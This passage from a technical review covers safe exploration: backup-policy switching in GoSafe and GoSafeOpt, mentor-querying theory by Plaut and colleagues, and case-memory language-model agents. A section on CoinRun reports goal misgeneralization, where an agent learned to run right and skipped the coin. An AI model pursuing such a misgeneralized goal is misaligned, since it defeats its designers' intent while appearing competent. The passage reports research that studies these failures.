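Here x is the robot's present state and ‖x − xₛ‖ is its distance from the stored one. The cautious estimate l(aₛ) is the clearance the backup kept in its own run. Lₓ is a second Lipschitz constant, the most clearance the robot can lose per unit of distance between x and xₛ. Ξ is the furthest the state can move between two checks.

The one-dimensional helicopter from the PI-SRL example shows how this works. A wall stands at 1.9 metres, and a safe run started at 1.6 metres and flew away from the wall to the target at 0. Its smallest clearance was 0.3 metres, at the start, and subtracting 0.05 metres for measurement error gives an l of 0.25. Let Lₓ be 1, so that starting the backup 10 centimetres closer to the wall reduces the clearance by at most 10 centimetres. Let Ξ be 0.1 metres.

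Now the helicopter tries a new setting, which happens to fly towards the wall:

| Position | Distance to nearest stored state | Lₓ × (distance + Ξ) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0 | 0.1 | Continue |
| 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Continue |
| 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.3, more than 0.25 | Switch to the backup |

At 1.8 metres, the backup still has a guaranteed clearance of 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05 metres. The check at 1.7 had already allowed for one more move of length Ξ, so the backup was certain to work at the next check, wherever the helicopter went. PI-SRL would not have called its baseline on this flight.

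The permitted distance, l/Lₓ − Ξ, is 0.15 metres here, but it varies with the stored run. A run that passed only 0.1 metres from the wall would permit no distance. When the robot switches, it takes the backup with the largest remaining clearance, l(aₛ) − Lₓ‖x − xₛ‖, so it may choose a very safe run over a closer but riskier one.

The helicopter in this example stops instantly on command. A real helicopter has momentum, so its state must include its speed, and Lₓ must account for how much clearance the helicopter loses with each extra metre per second of speed.

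### Collecting backups for free

GoSafeOpt's main purpose was to handle robots whose states have more dimensions. GoSafe's second stage searches a grid of states, and a grid with ten values per dimension has 1,000 points in three dimensions but a million in six. Sukhija and colleagues consider GoSafe impractical for states with more than about three dimensions.

GoSafeOpt drops the grid and the second stage. If a run with some setting was safe from start to finish, the part after any moment was safe too. The same setting is therefore a valid backup for every state the robot passed through, however it reaches that state next time. The algorithm stores all these states as a by-product of its SafeOpt experiments, and at each check it only has to compute distances to them.

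In exchange, the backups cover only states near paths the robot has already taken. Sukhija and colleagues examined this trade-off in a one-dimensional simulation with two separate safe regions. The algorithm reached the better region sooner when it alternated the search for distant settings with five SafeOpt steps rather than ten. When it took only one SafeOpt step before ten distant trials, it got stuck at a poor setting, presumably because it had too few backups for the distant trials to finish.

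### What the proofs promise and require

For both algorithms there is a proof that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no experiment ever violates a constraint. The user chooses δ. The proof for GoSafeOpt needs all of the following:

- The user knows at least one safe setting at the start, though it may perform badly.
- The robot always starts from the same known state and chooses among a finite number of settings.
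- Its motion is deterministic and smooth, and its state includes everything that affects what happens next.
- The reward and constraint functions have a *norm* of at most B, a number that the user knows. The norm measures how sharply a function varies by the standards of the chosen kernel, and the correct β depends on it.
- The user knows the Lipschitz constants.
- Errors in measuring the reward and constraints are independent and rarely large.
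- Sensors report the exact state at fixed intervals, and the user knows Ξ.
- Each constraint concerns the worst moment of a run, such as the closest approach to a wall.

GoSafe needs much the same, except that continuous monitoring replaces Ξ and the initial safe setting must have enough clearance to cover a whole grid cell.

Sukhija and colleagues show how to relax the requirement for exact sensors. If the position readings in the example could be wrong by up to 2 centimetres, two readings together could be wrong by up to 4, so Ξ would rise from 0.10 to 0.14 metres and the permitted distance would fall from 0.15 to 0.11 metres. The last item on the list is harder to relax. If the limit is on *total* wear, the run up to the switch and the backup's own run may each stay within it but exceed it together. SOOPER handles such constraints with a running budget.

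Determinism is a strong assumption for a robot flying in wind. A gust after the switch to the backup could push the robot off the path where that backup was safe, as extra steering noise caused PI-SRL's copied policy to fail in the parking task.

GoSafe and GoSafeOpt are also guaranteed to find a setting within any chosen tolerance ε of the best, but each needs a further condition. For GoSafe, the best setting's path must stay inside the largest region for which the robot can safely learn backups. For GoSafeOpt, SafeOpt's small steps must be able to reach the best setting from some setting already found to be safe. If the best way to swing a robot arm passes through states unlike any the arm has visited, the backup will interrupt the swing every time. Sukhija and colleagues reply that good settings tend to take the robot through much the same states as other safe ones. That is plausible when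 every setting makes the robot follow the same path, but less so when the best solution is a different movement.

### A pendulum and a robot arm

Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on hardware, without simulations. Their robot was a Furuta pendulum, a motorised arm that turns horizontally with a pole hinged to its end. The controller had to keep the pole upright, and both the arm and the pole had to stay within 90 degrees of their central positions. The algorithm tuned two parameters, with measurements 50 times a second, far fewer than the thousand typical in robotics.

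After 20 SafeOpt experiments and 100 to collect backups, the robot began to try distant settings. Most of them would have been unsafe, and the backup ended those runs early. The robot found a second safe region, with a slightly better controller than the best in the first. The pole never fell, even when the researchers repeated the whole procedure. A rival method that discourages failures without ruling them out found a similar controller after 28 experiments in one run and 18 in another, but it failed 10 and 7 times along the way. On this pendulum, the robot used well over a hundred extra experiments for safety and a small gain in reward, which would be easier to justify on a machine that a fall can break.

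GoSafeOpt was tested on a Franka arm with seven joints. The state was six numbers giving the position and velocity of the arm's tip. In simulation, each algorithm had 20 runs of 200 experiments. The first task was to reach a target quickly, and an exhaustive search had found two separate safe regions for this task. SafeOpt stayed in the region where it started and hardly improved on its initial setting. GoSafeOpt found the other region and came within 0.007 of the best reward, which was within the tolerance of 0.1.

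GoSafeOpt was safe in 99.9% of experiments, which implies about four failures in 4,000, while SafeOpt had none. The failures happened in GoSafeOpt's SafeOpt stage, not while it was trying distant settings, so the switching condition didn't cause them. Sukhija and colleagues expect that SafeOpt would have failed in the same way if it had started in the second region.

In the second simulated task, the arm had to follow a path closely and quickly. GoSafeOpt had no failures and did better than a version of SafeOpt designed to handle more parameters. The rival method from the pendulum test did about as well as GoSafeOpt but averaged more than 15 failures.

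The real arm had to follow a path past a wall. The algorithm tuned the arm's stiffness in three directions, between 0 and 1.2 times the manufacturer's values, and checked the switching condition 100 times a second. In three runs of 50 experiments, the arm never hit the wall, and the backup turned it away at least once. The final controller followed the path more accurately than the manufacturer's. In two directions it used 1.2 times the manufacturer's stiffness, the most allowed, so an even stiffer setting might have been better.

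If the 150 safe experiments are treated as independent trials, they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 2%. They are also weak evidence for the theorem, because neither hardware test met its conditions. Both used a fixed β instead of the one in the proof. The pendulum switched to a backup when its guaranteed clearance fell below 1 radian (about 57 degrees), a fixed limit the researchers picked. The arm used two fixed distances, a larger one around stored states with plenty of clearance and a smaller one around the rest. Such distances can preserve the guarantee if they are derived from Lₓ and Ξ, but Sukhija and colleagues chose theirs using a simulator and cautious trials on the arm. Taken literally, the published settings assign the larger distance to the states with less clearance, which may be a labeling error.

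### What if the constants are wrong?

In the helicopter example, suppose the true Lₓ is 2 but the user still believes it is 1. The helicopter switches at 1.8 metres as before, but the safety proof doesn't apply when Lₓ is underestimated, and the backup's clearance from there may be as low as 0.3 − 2 × 0.2 = −0.1 metres, which is inside the wall. With the correct value of 2, the permitted distance would be 0.025 metres and the helicopter would switch safely at 1.7. Overestimating Lₓ is safe but may stop all learning. If the user assumes 3, for example, the condition fails even at a stored state, and every new experiment ends at its first check.

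Sukhija and colleagues admit that their assumptions are hard to verify in practice. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) write in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that, as far as they know, every earlier implementation of a SafeOpt-type algorithm replaced the theoretical β with a heuristic, usually a constant such as 2, and so lost its guarantee. Calculating the correct β requires the norm bound B, which they say engineers currently cannot reliably derive from what they know about a machine. In their numerical experiments, too low a bound caused significant safety violations.

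*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) proposes an alternative, LoSBO, which certifies settings from only two known limits, a Lipschitz constant and the largest possible measurement error. The paper points out that the guarantee then holds with certainty, not just with high probability. Engineers are also more used to such limits, and may get them from physics or a detailed simulation. LoSBO would remove the need for B in GoSafe's first stage, but the switching condition would still need Lₓ and Ξ.

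A Lipschitz constant can be just as hard to find, however. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review, calls it "not trivial" to determine an upper bound in practice. Experiments alone can't establish one, because the function may change most sharply between measured points. The sharpest changes also tend to lie near the edge of the safe region. For example, if a controller multiplies its error by 0.9999 at every step, the error almost vanishes over 100,000 steps, but with a factor of 1.0001 it grows about 22,000-fold.

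### Estimating the constants, or doing without them

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) estimates the norm bound B from the data. After each experiment, the algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that agree with the results so far and uses one of the highest norms among them as the bound. In a test on 200 artificial functions, the estimate was too low for only two. The paper also tests SafeOpt on a function with a true norm of 5. With the assumed norm set to 1, SafeOpt tried unsafe settings, and with it set to 25, SafeOpt was too cautious to find the best setting in the time allowed. The new algorithm found the best setting without a failure. On a real Furuta pendulum, all 30 of its experiments were safe.

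This still requires prior knowledge. The proof assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as the random functions' norms, and the researchers concede that this amounts to a prior belief about the function.

The algorithm in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) needs neither the norm nor the Lipschitz constant. It also generates random functions consistent with the data, but uses their lowest and highest values at each setting directly as its bounds. It can allow for sudden jumps, which no Lipschitz constant permits, if the random functions include them. It tuned a Furuta pendulum in 20 experiments without a violation. The guarantee now depends on whether the functions the user chose to generate resemble the real one, which may be easier to judge than a norm but is no easier to prove.

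Like SafeOpt, both of these algorithms certify whole settings before a run. The algorithm in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) switches policies during a run, with one threshold for handing control to a safety policy and another for handing it back. In GoSafe, by contrast, once the backup takes control it keeps it until the run ends.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* reports a demanding hardware test of SOOPER, which works within a cost budget. A remote-controlled race car, choosing its controls 60 times a second, learned to reach a goal behind three tyres. Its baseline came from a simulator. Over five repetitions, the car ended up with about twice the baseline's reward and stayed within its cost limit throughout. SOOPER's proof, like GoSafeOpt's, needs a known norm bound. The working version estimates uncertainty from how much the predictions of several neural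 networks disagree, so the car's safety depended on the networks disagreeing wherever their predictions were wrong.

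## Asking a mentor in unfamiliar states: what can be proved

GoSafe and SOOPER both start with a safe policy and known limits on how sharply the robot's behaviour can change. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied an agent that starts with neither but can ask a *mentor*, a baseline policy that shows the action it would take in the current state. They examined when such an agent can avoid disaster nearly as well as its mentor while asking less and less often.

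The agent needs some kind of outside help. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) explain why with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent starts in a state with two actions. One leads to high reward forever (Heaven) and the other to low reward forever (Hell), and the agent has no information about which is which. Any rule it uses to choose will lead to Hell in some environment.

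Most learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that every error can be repaired, often because someone regularly resets the agent. Other researchers give the agent prior knowledge, such as GoSafe's initial safe setting. An agent with a mentor can instead learn which action to take without trying the options itself.

### Surviving every step

Let μ(s, a) be the chance that action a in state s avoids catastrophe on the present step, given that there has been none so far. Catastrophe here means any irreparable harm. Over T steps, the agent's overall chance of survival is the product

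μ(s₁, a₁) × μ(s₂, a₂) × … × μ(s_T, a_T)

An agent that runs a 1 in 10,000 risk on every step has a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 steps. The total risk therefore has to be small, not just the average risk per step.

The agent's *regret* is the mentor's overall chance of survival minus its own. Plaut and colleagues want both regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero as T grows. Regret can approach zero even though risks add up over time, because the agent knows T in advance and can be more careful when the task is longer.

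The agent learns only from the mentor's answers. It never observes μ, because in reality people can see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. The guarantee compares the agent with the mentor, so if the mentor is bound to crash eventually, an agent that does the same has little regret. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use AI for a task if no mentor is almost always safe at it.

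### Borrowing the mentor's answer

To decide when to ask, the agent needs a reason to think that an answer given in one state applies in another. Plaut and colleagues call their assumption *local generalization*. With m(s) for the mentor's action in state s, it requires that for any two states s and s′,

|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × ‖s − s′‖

Both terms on the left are chances of survival in the *same* state, s. The first is the chance if the agent takes the mentor's action for s, and the second is the chance if it takes the mentor's action for s′. Using the action for s′ can therefore lower the chance of survival by at most L times the distance between the two states. If L is 0.5 and the states are 0.04 apart, the chance falls by at most 0.02.

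Local generalization resembles PI-SRL's smoothness assumptions, but it has a definite limit and doesn't require nearby states to have similar best actions. When the car is heading straight at an obstacle, the mentor turns in opposite directions on either side of centre, but local generalization can still hold if either turn clears the obstacle from both positions.

The agent needs to measure distances, but it doesn't need to know L. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 and 3.1 millimetres wide, which usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, the assumption could fail for a description that records only the width. They reply that a better description would place the two spots far apart. That makes the assumption easier to satisfy in theory, but the agent then has to measure distance in that description, which may require knowing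 about the jump.

### The algorithm

The agent's memory holds states in which it asked for help, each with the mentor's answer. At every step it does the following:

1. A *default learner*, which would work well if no error were catastrophic, proposes an action.
2. The agent looks only at stored cases in which the mentor chose that same action, and finds the nearest one.
3. If that case is more than θ away, or there is no such case, the agent asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action and stores the new case.
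4. Otherwise, the agent takes the proposed action.

The agent also asks the mentor on a small random share of steps, regardless of the state, and uses the answers to train the default learner. One possible learner keeps a weighted list of candidate policies. After each answer, it lowers the weights of the policies that would have acted differently. To make a proposal, it picks a policy with probability proportional to its weight and proposes that policy's action.

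Suppose a car's state is a single number and θ is 0.1. The mentor has braked at 0.30 and continued at 0.50, and the car is now at 0.42. If the learner proposes continuing, the nearest case where the mentor continued is 0.08 away, which is within θ, so the car continues. If the learner proposes braking, the nearest case where the mentor braked is 0.12 away, so the agent asks the mentor. PI-SRL would copy the nearest case and continue. In this method, as in SPIBB's helicopter test, the stored cases only determine whether the agent may take the action the learner proposes.

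Comparing cases with the same action limits the risk that each unaided step can add. The mentor took the proposed action in a state at most θ away from the current one, so by local generalization that action adds at most Lθ to the risk.

### Why local generalization is not enough

Plaut and colleagues proved that, even with local generalization, any algorithm whose share of queries approaches zero has worst-case regret that approaches 1 as T grows. So for large T, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in some environment where its mentor never would. This is true even if the agent knows L and the whole sequence of states in advance.

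The proof uses an environment with two actions, where the state is a random number between 0 and 1. It divides this interval into f equal sections. In each section, one action is completely safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and knowing which action is safe in one section doesn't help predict which is safe in the next. The dangerous action's risk is zero at the edges of a section and rises to L/(2f) in the middle. Both actions are therefore equally safe at each border, so the safe action can change there without breaking the smoothness rule.

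Suppose T is a million, L is 1, there are 10,000 sections, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections never receive a question, so the agent has to guess there and is wrong about half the time, or on about 450,000 steps. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so the agent's overall chance of survival is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor is certain to survive.

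In the proof, the number of sections grows faster than the number of questions, so that the agent cannot ask in all of them, but more slowly than T, because too many sections would make each error too mild. With a million sections, even an agent that was wrong on every step would survive about 78% of the time.

### When the mentor is learnable

The mentor in that construction follows an arbitrary pattern that gets more complicated as T grows. Real mentors may be more regular. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that the agent knows and that is simple enough to learn.

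They measure simplicity by the *VC dimension*, the largest number of states for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. For example, the class of all rules of the form "brake if the obstacle is nearer than c metres" has VC dimension 1. For any one distance, some of these rules brake and others don't, but no rule brakes for the further of two obstacles without also braking for the nearer one. In the negative result, the VC dimension equals the number of sections, which has no limit.

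A finite VC dimension is enough if the states are *smooth*, meaning that no region is more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform distribution. Without smoothness, Plaut and colleagues require a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is a stricter condition. Even the braking rules have an infinite Littlestone dimension, because an adversary could keep choosing distances closer to the unknown cut-off.

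Under either condition, both the regret and the share of queries approach zero. The proof limits how many unaided mistakes the agent makes and how much each one costs, then multiplies the two. The 2025 version makes the arithmetic easy to follow. With n for the number of dimensions of the state, Plaut and colleagues set

θ = T^(−1/(n+1)), with about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) random questions

For a one-dimensional state, a million steps and L = 1, and with other constants left out, this works out as follows:

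- The agent asks about 31,600 random questions, or one every 32 steps.
- The default learner disagrees with the mentor on about 32 steps in total, because it learns only from those questions.
- θ is 0.001, so each unaided mistake adds at most 0.001 to the risk.
- The total added risk is at most 32 × 0.001, or about 0.03.

The constants are not negligible. The bound on mistakes includes the VC dimension times the logarithm of the number of random questions, which is about 10 here, so even with a VC dimension of 1, the limit on added risk is closer to 0.3.

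The original 2024 settings lead to more questions but less risk. Leaving out constants again, the figures are about 100,000 questions and an added risk of 0.01.

The proof must still show that the agent doesn't ask too often about unfamiliar states. Only about 1/θⁿ stored states could fit into a space one unit wide if they were all at least θ apart, but two can be much closer. Suppose the learner proposes braking in a state where the mentor continues. The agent stores the state under "continue", so a later proposal to brake in almost the same place leads to another question. Plaut and colleagues therefore count separately the questions where the mentor's action differs from the learner's proposal. Each one is a mistake by the default learner, and they have already limited the number of those mistakes.

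Some assumption like local generalization is necessary even when the mentor is learnable. If every departure from the mentor's action were fatal, the agent would have to avoid every mistake, which Plaut and colleagues prove is impossible in general, even with smooth states and a finite VC dimension.

### From survival to reward

An agent that avoids disaster may still achieve nothing else. The 2024 paper ended with the question of whether an agent can also earn high reward when some actions are irreversible and it gets only one attempt. The 2025 extension shows that it can, under similar conditions.

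Plaut and colleagues first had to change how they compared the agent with the mentor. In the survival model, regret is the difference between their chances of avoiding catastrophe in the states the agent visits. If the agent flies a helicopter into a state from which nobody could recover, the mentor would crash there too, so the crash adds no regret. To count the earlier mistake, the user has to define catastrophe as entering such a state rather than as the crash. Many earlier results on reward have the same weakness, because they count an agent as successful even when it is stuck in a state where every action is equally bad.

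The new regret compares two separate runs from the same start, one by the mentor and one by the agent. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent reaches Hell, the agent loses up to one point on every later step. Local generalization now applies to where actions lead, so when the agent borrows the mentor's action from a state at distance d, the probability of any set of next states may change by at most L × d.

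The algorithm stays the same. The proof splits the agent's loss into two parts: reward lost because its actions are worse than the mentor's in the states it visits, and reward lost because it visits worse states. The second part is harder to limit because one wrong action can affect every later step.

The solution relies on the agent never seeing μ. For any set of states, Plaut and colleagues can choose μ so that "catastrophe" means missing that set when the mentor would have reached it. The agent behaves the same way under every such choice, so the survival guarantee covers all of them at once. Therefore, the agent's chance of being in any given set of states stays close to the mentor's. If the total difference over the run is at most 0.03, and being in the wrong state loses at most one point per step, the loss over a million steps is at most about 30,000 points, or 0.03 per step.

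The algorithm is guaranteed only to match the mentor. It ignores rewards and learns only what the mentor would do, whereas PI-SRL and SPIBB aim to improve on their baselines. Plaut and colleagues point to a 2019 result by Kosoy in which an agent with a suboptimal mentor approaches the best possible reward, provided the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. That result assumes a finite number of states and of possible environments.

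The theory also assumes that the agent sees the complete state and that the mentor always gives the same answer in the same state. Wind would violate the first assumption in the helicopter task, because it isn't among the twelve numbers that describe the helicopter. A human pilot acting as mentor would probably violate the second.

### What extra dimensions cost

For reward, the regret grows at most in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), apart from constants and logarithms. Dividing by T gives an average loss per step of T^(−1/(2n+2)). If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the bound gives these figures:

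| Dimensions of the state (n) | Average loss per step after a million steps | Steps needed to bring it down to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 1 million |
| 4 | 0.25 | 10 billion |
| 12 | 0.59 | 10²⁶ |

The number of questions grows at the same rate, so the second column also gives the approximate share of steps on which the agent may need help. With the helicopter's twelve dimensions, the agent might ask a mentor roughly 590,000 questions in a million steps and still lose more than half the available reward. At ten decisions a second, 10²⁶ steps would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ years.

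The cause is the number of cases needed to cover the space. Halving θ doubles that number in one dimension but multiplies it by 4,096 in twelve. The formula for θ therefore gives a very loose threshold to keep the number of questions manageable. For n = 12 and a million steps, θ is 0.35, about a third of the width of a space one unit wide in every dimension. Irreversibility doesn't seem to cause the bad exponent, since Plaut and colleagues note that Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent in 2012 for environments where every error is recoverable.

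These are worst-case limits, and results in practice can be much better. PI-SRL's helicopter has a twelve-dimensional state, but the baseline policy controlled it for only about one step in nine, presumably because the helicopter stayed near a few familiar paths. The theorem doesn't account for this. Plaut and colleagues suggest starting the agent with recorded data, so that it wouldn't have to cover the whole state space by asking the mentor.

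They also say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, for two reasons. First, the list of candidate policies can be too long. With the 2024 settings for a one-dimensional state and a million steps, it may need 410,000 entries for a VC dimension of 1 and about 7 × 10¹⁶ for a VC dimension of 3. Second, the agent must measure distances perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar states.

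### Deferring without a distance

A more recent theory uses expected reward instead of distance to decide when a mentor should take over. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that considers every computable explanation of its world and gives more weight to shorter ones. Real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also believes that a very negative reward, −M, is possible. A mentor takes over whenever the value it predicts falls to −1 or below.

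The agent's predicted value falls when something happens for the first time, because its experience can't rule out that the event brings a reward of −M forever. Suppose the agent gives that explanation a probability of 1 in 1,000, and M is 2,000. The predicted value is then at most 1 − 2,001/1,000, or −1.001, so the agent hands over control to the mentor. After a long run of good rewards, anything new could lower the agent's rewards far more than it could raise them.

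Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent never triggers a given kind of event before a mentor has, provided that a short program can recognise the event and M is large enough. The agent also learns to perform about as well as its best mentor. The number of steps on which it falls noticeably short grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3), and the exponent doesn't depend on the number of dimensions.

The necessary M doubles with every extra bit in the program that recognises the event. An event that takes 100 bits to describe would need an M of at least about 10³⁰ times an unknown constant. The larger M is, the more often the agent defers. The agent can't tell good novelty from bad, so it would also avoid a harmless achievement that no mentor can match. No computer can run the agent exactly, because the agent has to consider every possible program. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks can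 approximate it, but they haven't tested this.

### An agent that asked too late

The two papers by Plaut and his co-authors contain no experiments, but Plaut also took part in an early test of the general idea. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, and the agent learned to run right. In the test levels the coin could be anywhere, and the agent often jumped over it and kept running. The agent had learned a goal that matched the intended one only during training, which is called *goal misgeneralization*.

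The mentor was a second agent, trained on the test levels. The first agent asked it for help when it was unsure what to do, for instance when even its most likely action had a low probability. Trinh and colleagues tried five measures of uncertainty on 1,000 levels. With each measure, the agent did better than it did without help, but it asked mostly at the far right wall, after it had missed the coin. It rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of a level, even though the coin's position was the actual difference from training.

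Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, a method closer to a distance threshold. It trains a neural network to map familiar observations close to a single point, and treats an observation as unfamiliar if it lands far away. This worked better, especially when the network received the agent's internal features instead of the raw image. But asking at random moments did about as well as Deep SVDD, and clearly better than the five uncertainty measures. They suspect that random questions helped because many came early in the level, before the agent had passed the coin.

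To see what was missing, Trinh and colleagues trained two more rules on the test levels. With the rule that used the raw image, the agent asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. With the rule that used the agent's internal features, it asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it wasn't, mainly near ledges, where the coin often was. They conclude that the agent's features didn't represent the coin, because the agent had never needed to notice it to earn its reward.

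This is a serious problem for any agent that measures similarity with features from its own training. If two states differ only in where the coin is, their features may be almost identical, although the mentor would act differently in each. The agent would then have no reason to ask in the second state, and reusing the mentor's action from the first could be much worse than what the mentor would do there. That would violate local generalization for any reasonable L, because the distance between the states is nearly zero.

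### Later tests

Several of the same researchers ran a much larger comparison a year later. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) tested 23 methods of deciding when to hand over control in 19 environments, including CoinRun, grid mazes and simulated robot arms. The agent had mastered its training tasks but had never worked with an expert, and each handover in the test reduced the reward.

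No method came first in more than three environments. Asking at random, at a rate tuned beforehand, again beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Simple uncertainty measures significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments, so Deep SVDD's advantage in the 2024 experiment doesn't seem to be general.

Danesh and colleagues also trained handover rules directly on the test tasks to see what was achievable. These did substantially better in 10 environments. A more accurate way of choosing the threshold helped much less, so they blame the simplicity of the rules, most of which compare a single number with a cut-off. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm also makes this kind of comparison, but it counts only cases with the same action and learns from the answers, which the tested methods did not.

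In *When to ASK*, Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026) replaced the mentor with a language model. Their agent had to cross a frozen lake with holes in the ice, and consulted the model when its own network's predictions varied too much. On maps the same size as those used to train the agent, the advice brought no real gain, and one mid-sized model reduced the success rate from 79% to 71%. On smaller maps, where the agent alone almost always failed, the two largest models raised the success rate to as much as 95%, but the agent consulted them on every step. The result shows that a capable adviser can help in unfamiliar surroundings, but it does not show that the agent could identify when to ask.

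A fixed limit on questions causes a different problem, because the agent may use them up before conditions change. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper, describes a test in which the goal moved halfway through training. By then, every method had used all but about one of its allowed questions. The theory of Plaut and colleagues limits the expected number of questions but assumes the agent can always ask another, so its guarantee wouldn't cover an agent with a fixed limit.

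An agent with no mentor can still decline to act. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru, Plaut and colleagues (2025) gave 12 language models 144 simulated tasks with incomplete instructions, such as transferring money or controlling a door lock. Telling the models to quit if they couldn't rule out harm raised their average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered their helpfulness by 0.03. Telling them only that they could quit raised safety by 0.17.

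The effect varied widely between models. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks, and its safety score rose from 1.0 to 2.2. Llama 3.1 8B never quit, and its score fell slightly. One of the 12 models, Qwen3-32B, also scored all the runs, including its own. All the tasks were designed to be risky, so the experiment doesn't show how often these models would quit harmless ones.

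## Language-model agents that act from stored cases

Since 2025, case-based reinforcement learning has taken a new form in agents built on large language models. In these agents, a state is a task described in words, such as a research question, and an action is a plan or a command. Because retraining a large model after every task is expensive and can make it lose older skills, these agents leave the model unchanged and learn by adding cases to a memory.

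### Memento learns which cases to retrieve

*Memento* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that answers research questions with web search, code and other tools. One language model, the planner, breaks the question into subtasks, and another carries them out. When the task ends, the agent stores a case consisting of the task, the plan and a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. Memento keeps its failures so that the planner can avoid repeating them, whereas PI-SRL discards its bad episodes.

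The agent's policy is

π(a | s, M) = Σ μ(c | s, M) × p(a | s, c)

The sum runs over every case c in the memory M. The first factor, μ, is the probability that the agent retrieves case c in state s. The second, p, is the probability that the language model takes action a after reading that case. Suppose the memory holds two cases, which the agent retrieves with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. If the model starts with a web search 90% of the time after reading the first case and 20% of the time after the second, the probability that the agent starts with a search is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

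The model's weights are fixed, so p can't change and all the learning happens in μ. In the simpler version, the agent retrieves the K cases whose task descriptions are most similar to the present one. In the learned version, a small neural network estimates Q(s, c), the probability that the agent will succeed at task s after reading case c. It learns from the agent's records of which cases it read and whether it then succeeded. In theory, the best retrieval policy μ is proportional to exp(Q/α), where a larger α makes the choice of cases more varied, but in practice the agent takes the K cases with the highest Q.

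On seven sets of factual questions, the agent scored 80.4 out of 100 with its memory and 72.2 without it. The memory also raised scores by 4.7 to 9.6 points on three sets of questions from which the agent had stored no cases. The agent did best when it retrieved four cases at a time and slightly worse when it retrieved 32.

Memento also ranked first on the validation questions of GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step tasks, solving 87.88% of them in at least one of three attempts. The agent stored cases from its earlier attempts as it went. The same two models solved 70.91% in a single attempt.

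Memory helped much less in a test of continual learning. After five rounds, the agent scored 85.44% with learned retrieval, 84.85% with plain similarity and 84.47% with no cases at all. The version without cases had started at 78.65%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the case memory.

### A threshold, but no trusted baseline

Memento has no rule for declining to use a case. The retrieval probabilities over the stored cases add up to 1, so there is no option to use none of them, and the agent always takes the top K, however poor the match. The learned version has the same gap, because the formula for μ depends only on the differences between Q values. If a memory holds two cases with Q values of 0.90 and 0.85, the agent retrieves them with the same probabilities as if the values were 0.10 and 0.05, even though the lower values predict failure with either case. Q could serve as a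 risk function if the agent refused cases below some value, but Memento doesn't do this. The language model may ignore an unhelpful case, but nothing ensures that it does.

The agent in *MemRL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses Memento's formula but considers only cases whose similarity to the present task exceeds a threshold, δ. It ranks those cases by a mixture of similarity and past usefulness. After each task, it moves the usefulness of every case it read part of the way towards the reward. A failure therefore lowers a case's value, which never happens in PI-SRL. The threshold has to suit the task. *Evolve Together, Fall into Place*, a 2026 comparison of such agents, sets it at 0.38 for one benchmark and 0.62 for another.

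If no case passes the threshold, MemRL's agent relies on the language model alone, without memory. Nobody has verified that this fallback is safe, whereas PI-SRL falls back on a controller that has flown without crashing. Zhang and colleagues describe MemRL's fallback as a form of exploration, which PI-SRL's agent avoids in unknown states. The threshold can protect the agent from an irrelevant case, but not from a harmful action that the model generates on its own.

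Another option is to be stricter about what enters the memory. The data-science agent in *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science* (Stocker, 2026) stores a solution only if its code ran, produced a score, beat the best result so far and differed enough from the stored cases. It records outright failures separately, as warnings. In four runs on each of two competitions, the agent did slightly better with retrieval on one but improved more without it on the other.

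### When a stored lesson misleads

A case can pass any similarity threshold and still be the wrong one to apply. Iscan (2026), in *Learning When to Remember*, describes a coding agent that kept applying old fixes to errors that only looked familiar. A locked database and an outdated database structure produced almost identical error messages, but the first required closing a leftover connection and the second required rerunning an update.

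Iscan's remedy is a controller that can also use no memory, abstain or ask for feedback. It learns from a reward of 2 for a verified success and a penalty of 4 for using a wrong memory. Based on those two values alone, using a memory is better than ignoring it only if the memory is right more than two-thirds of the time. The controller never used a wrong memory in a 200-case test, but the test used recorded data rather than an agent repairing software.

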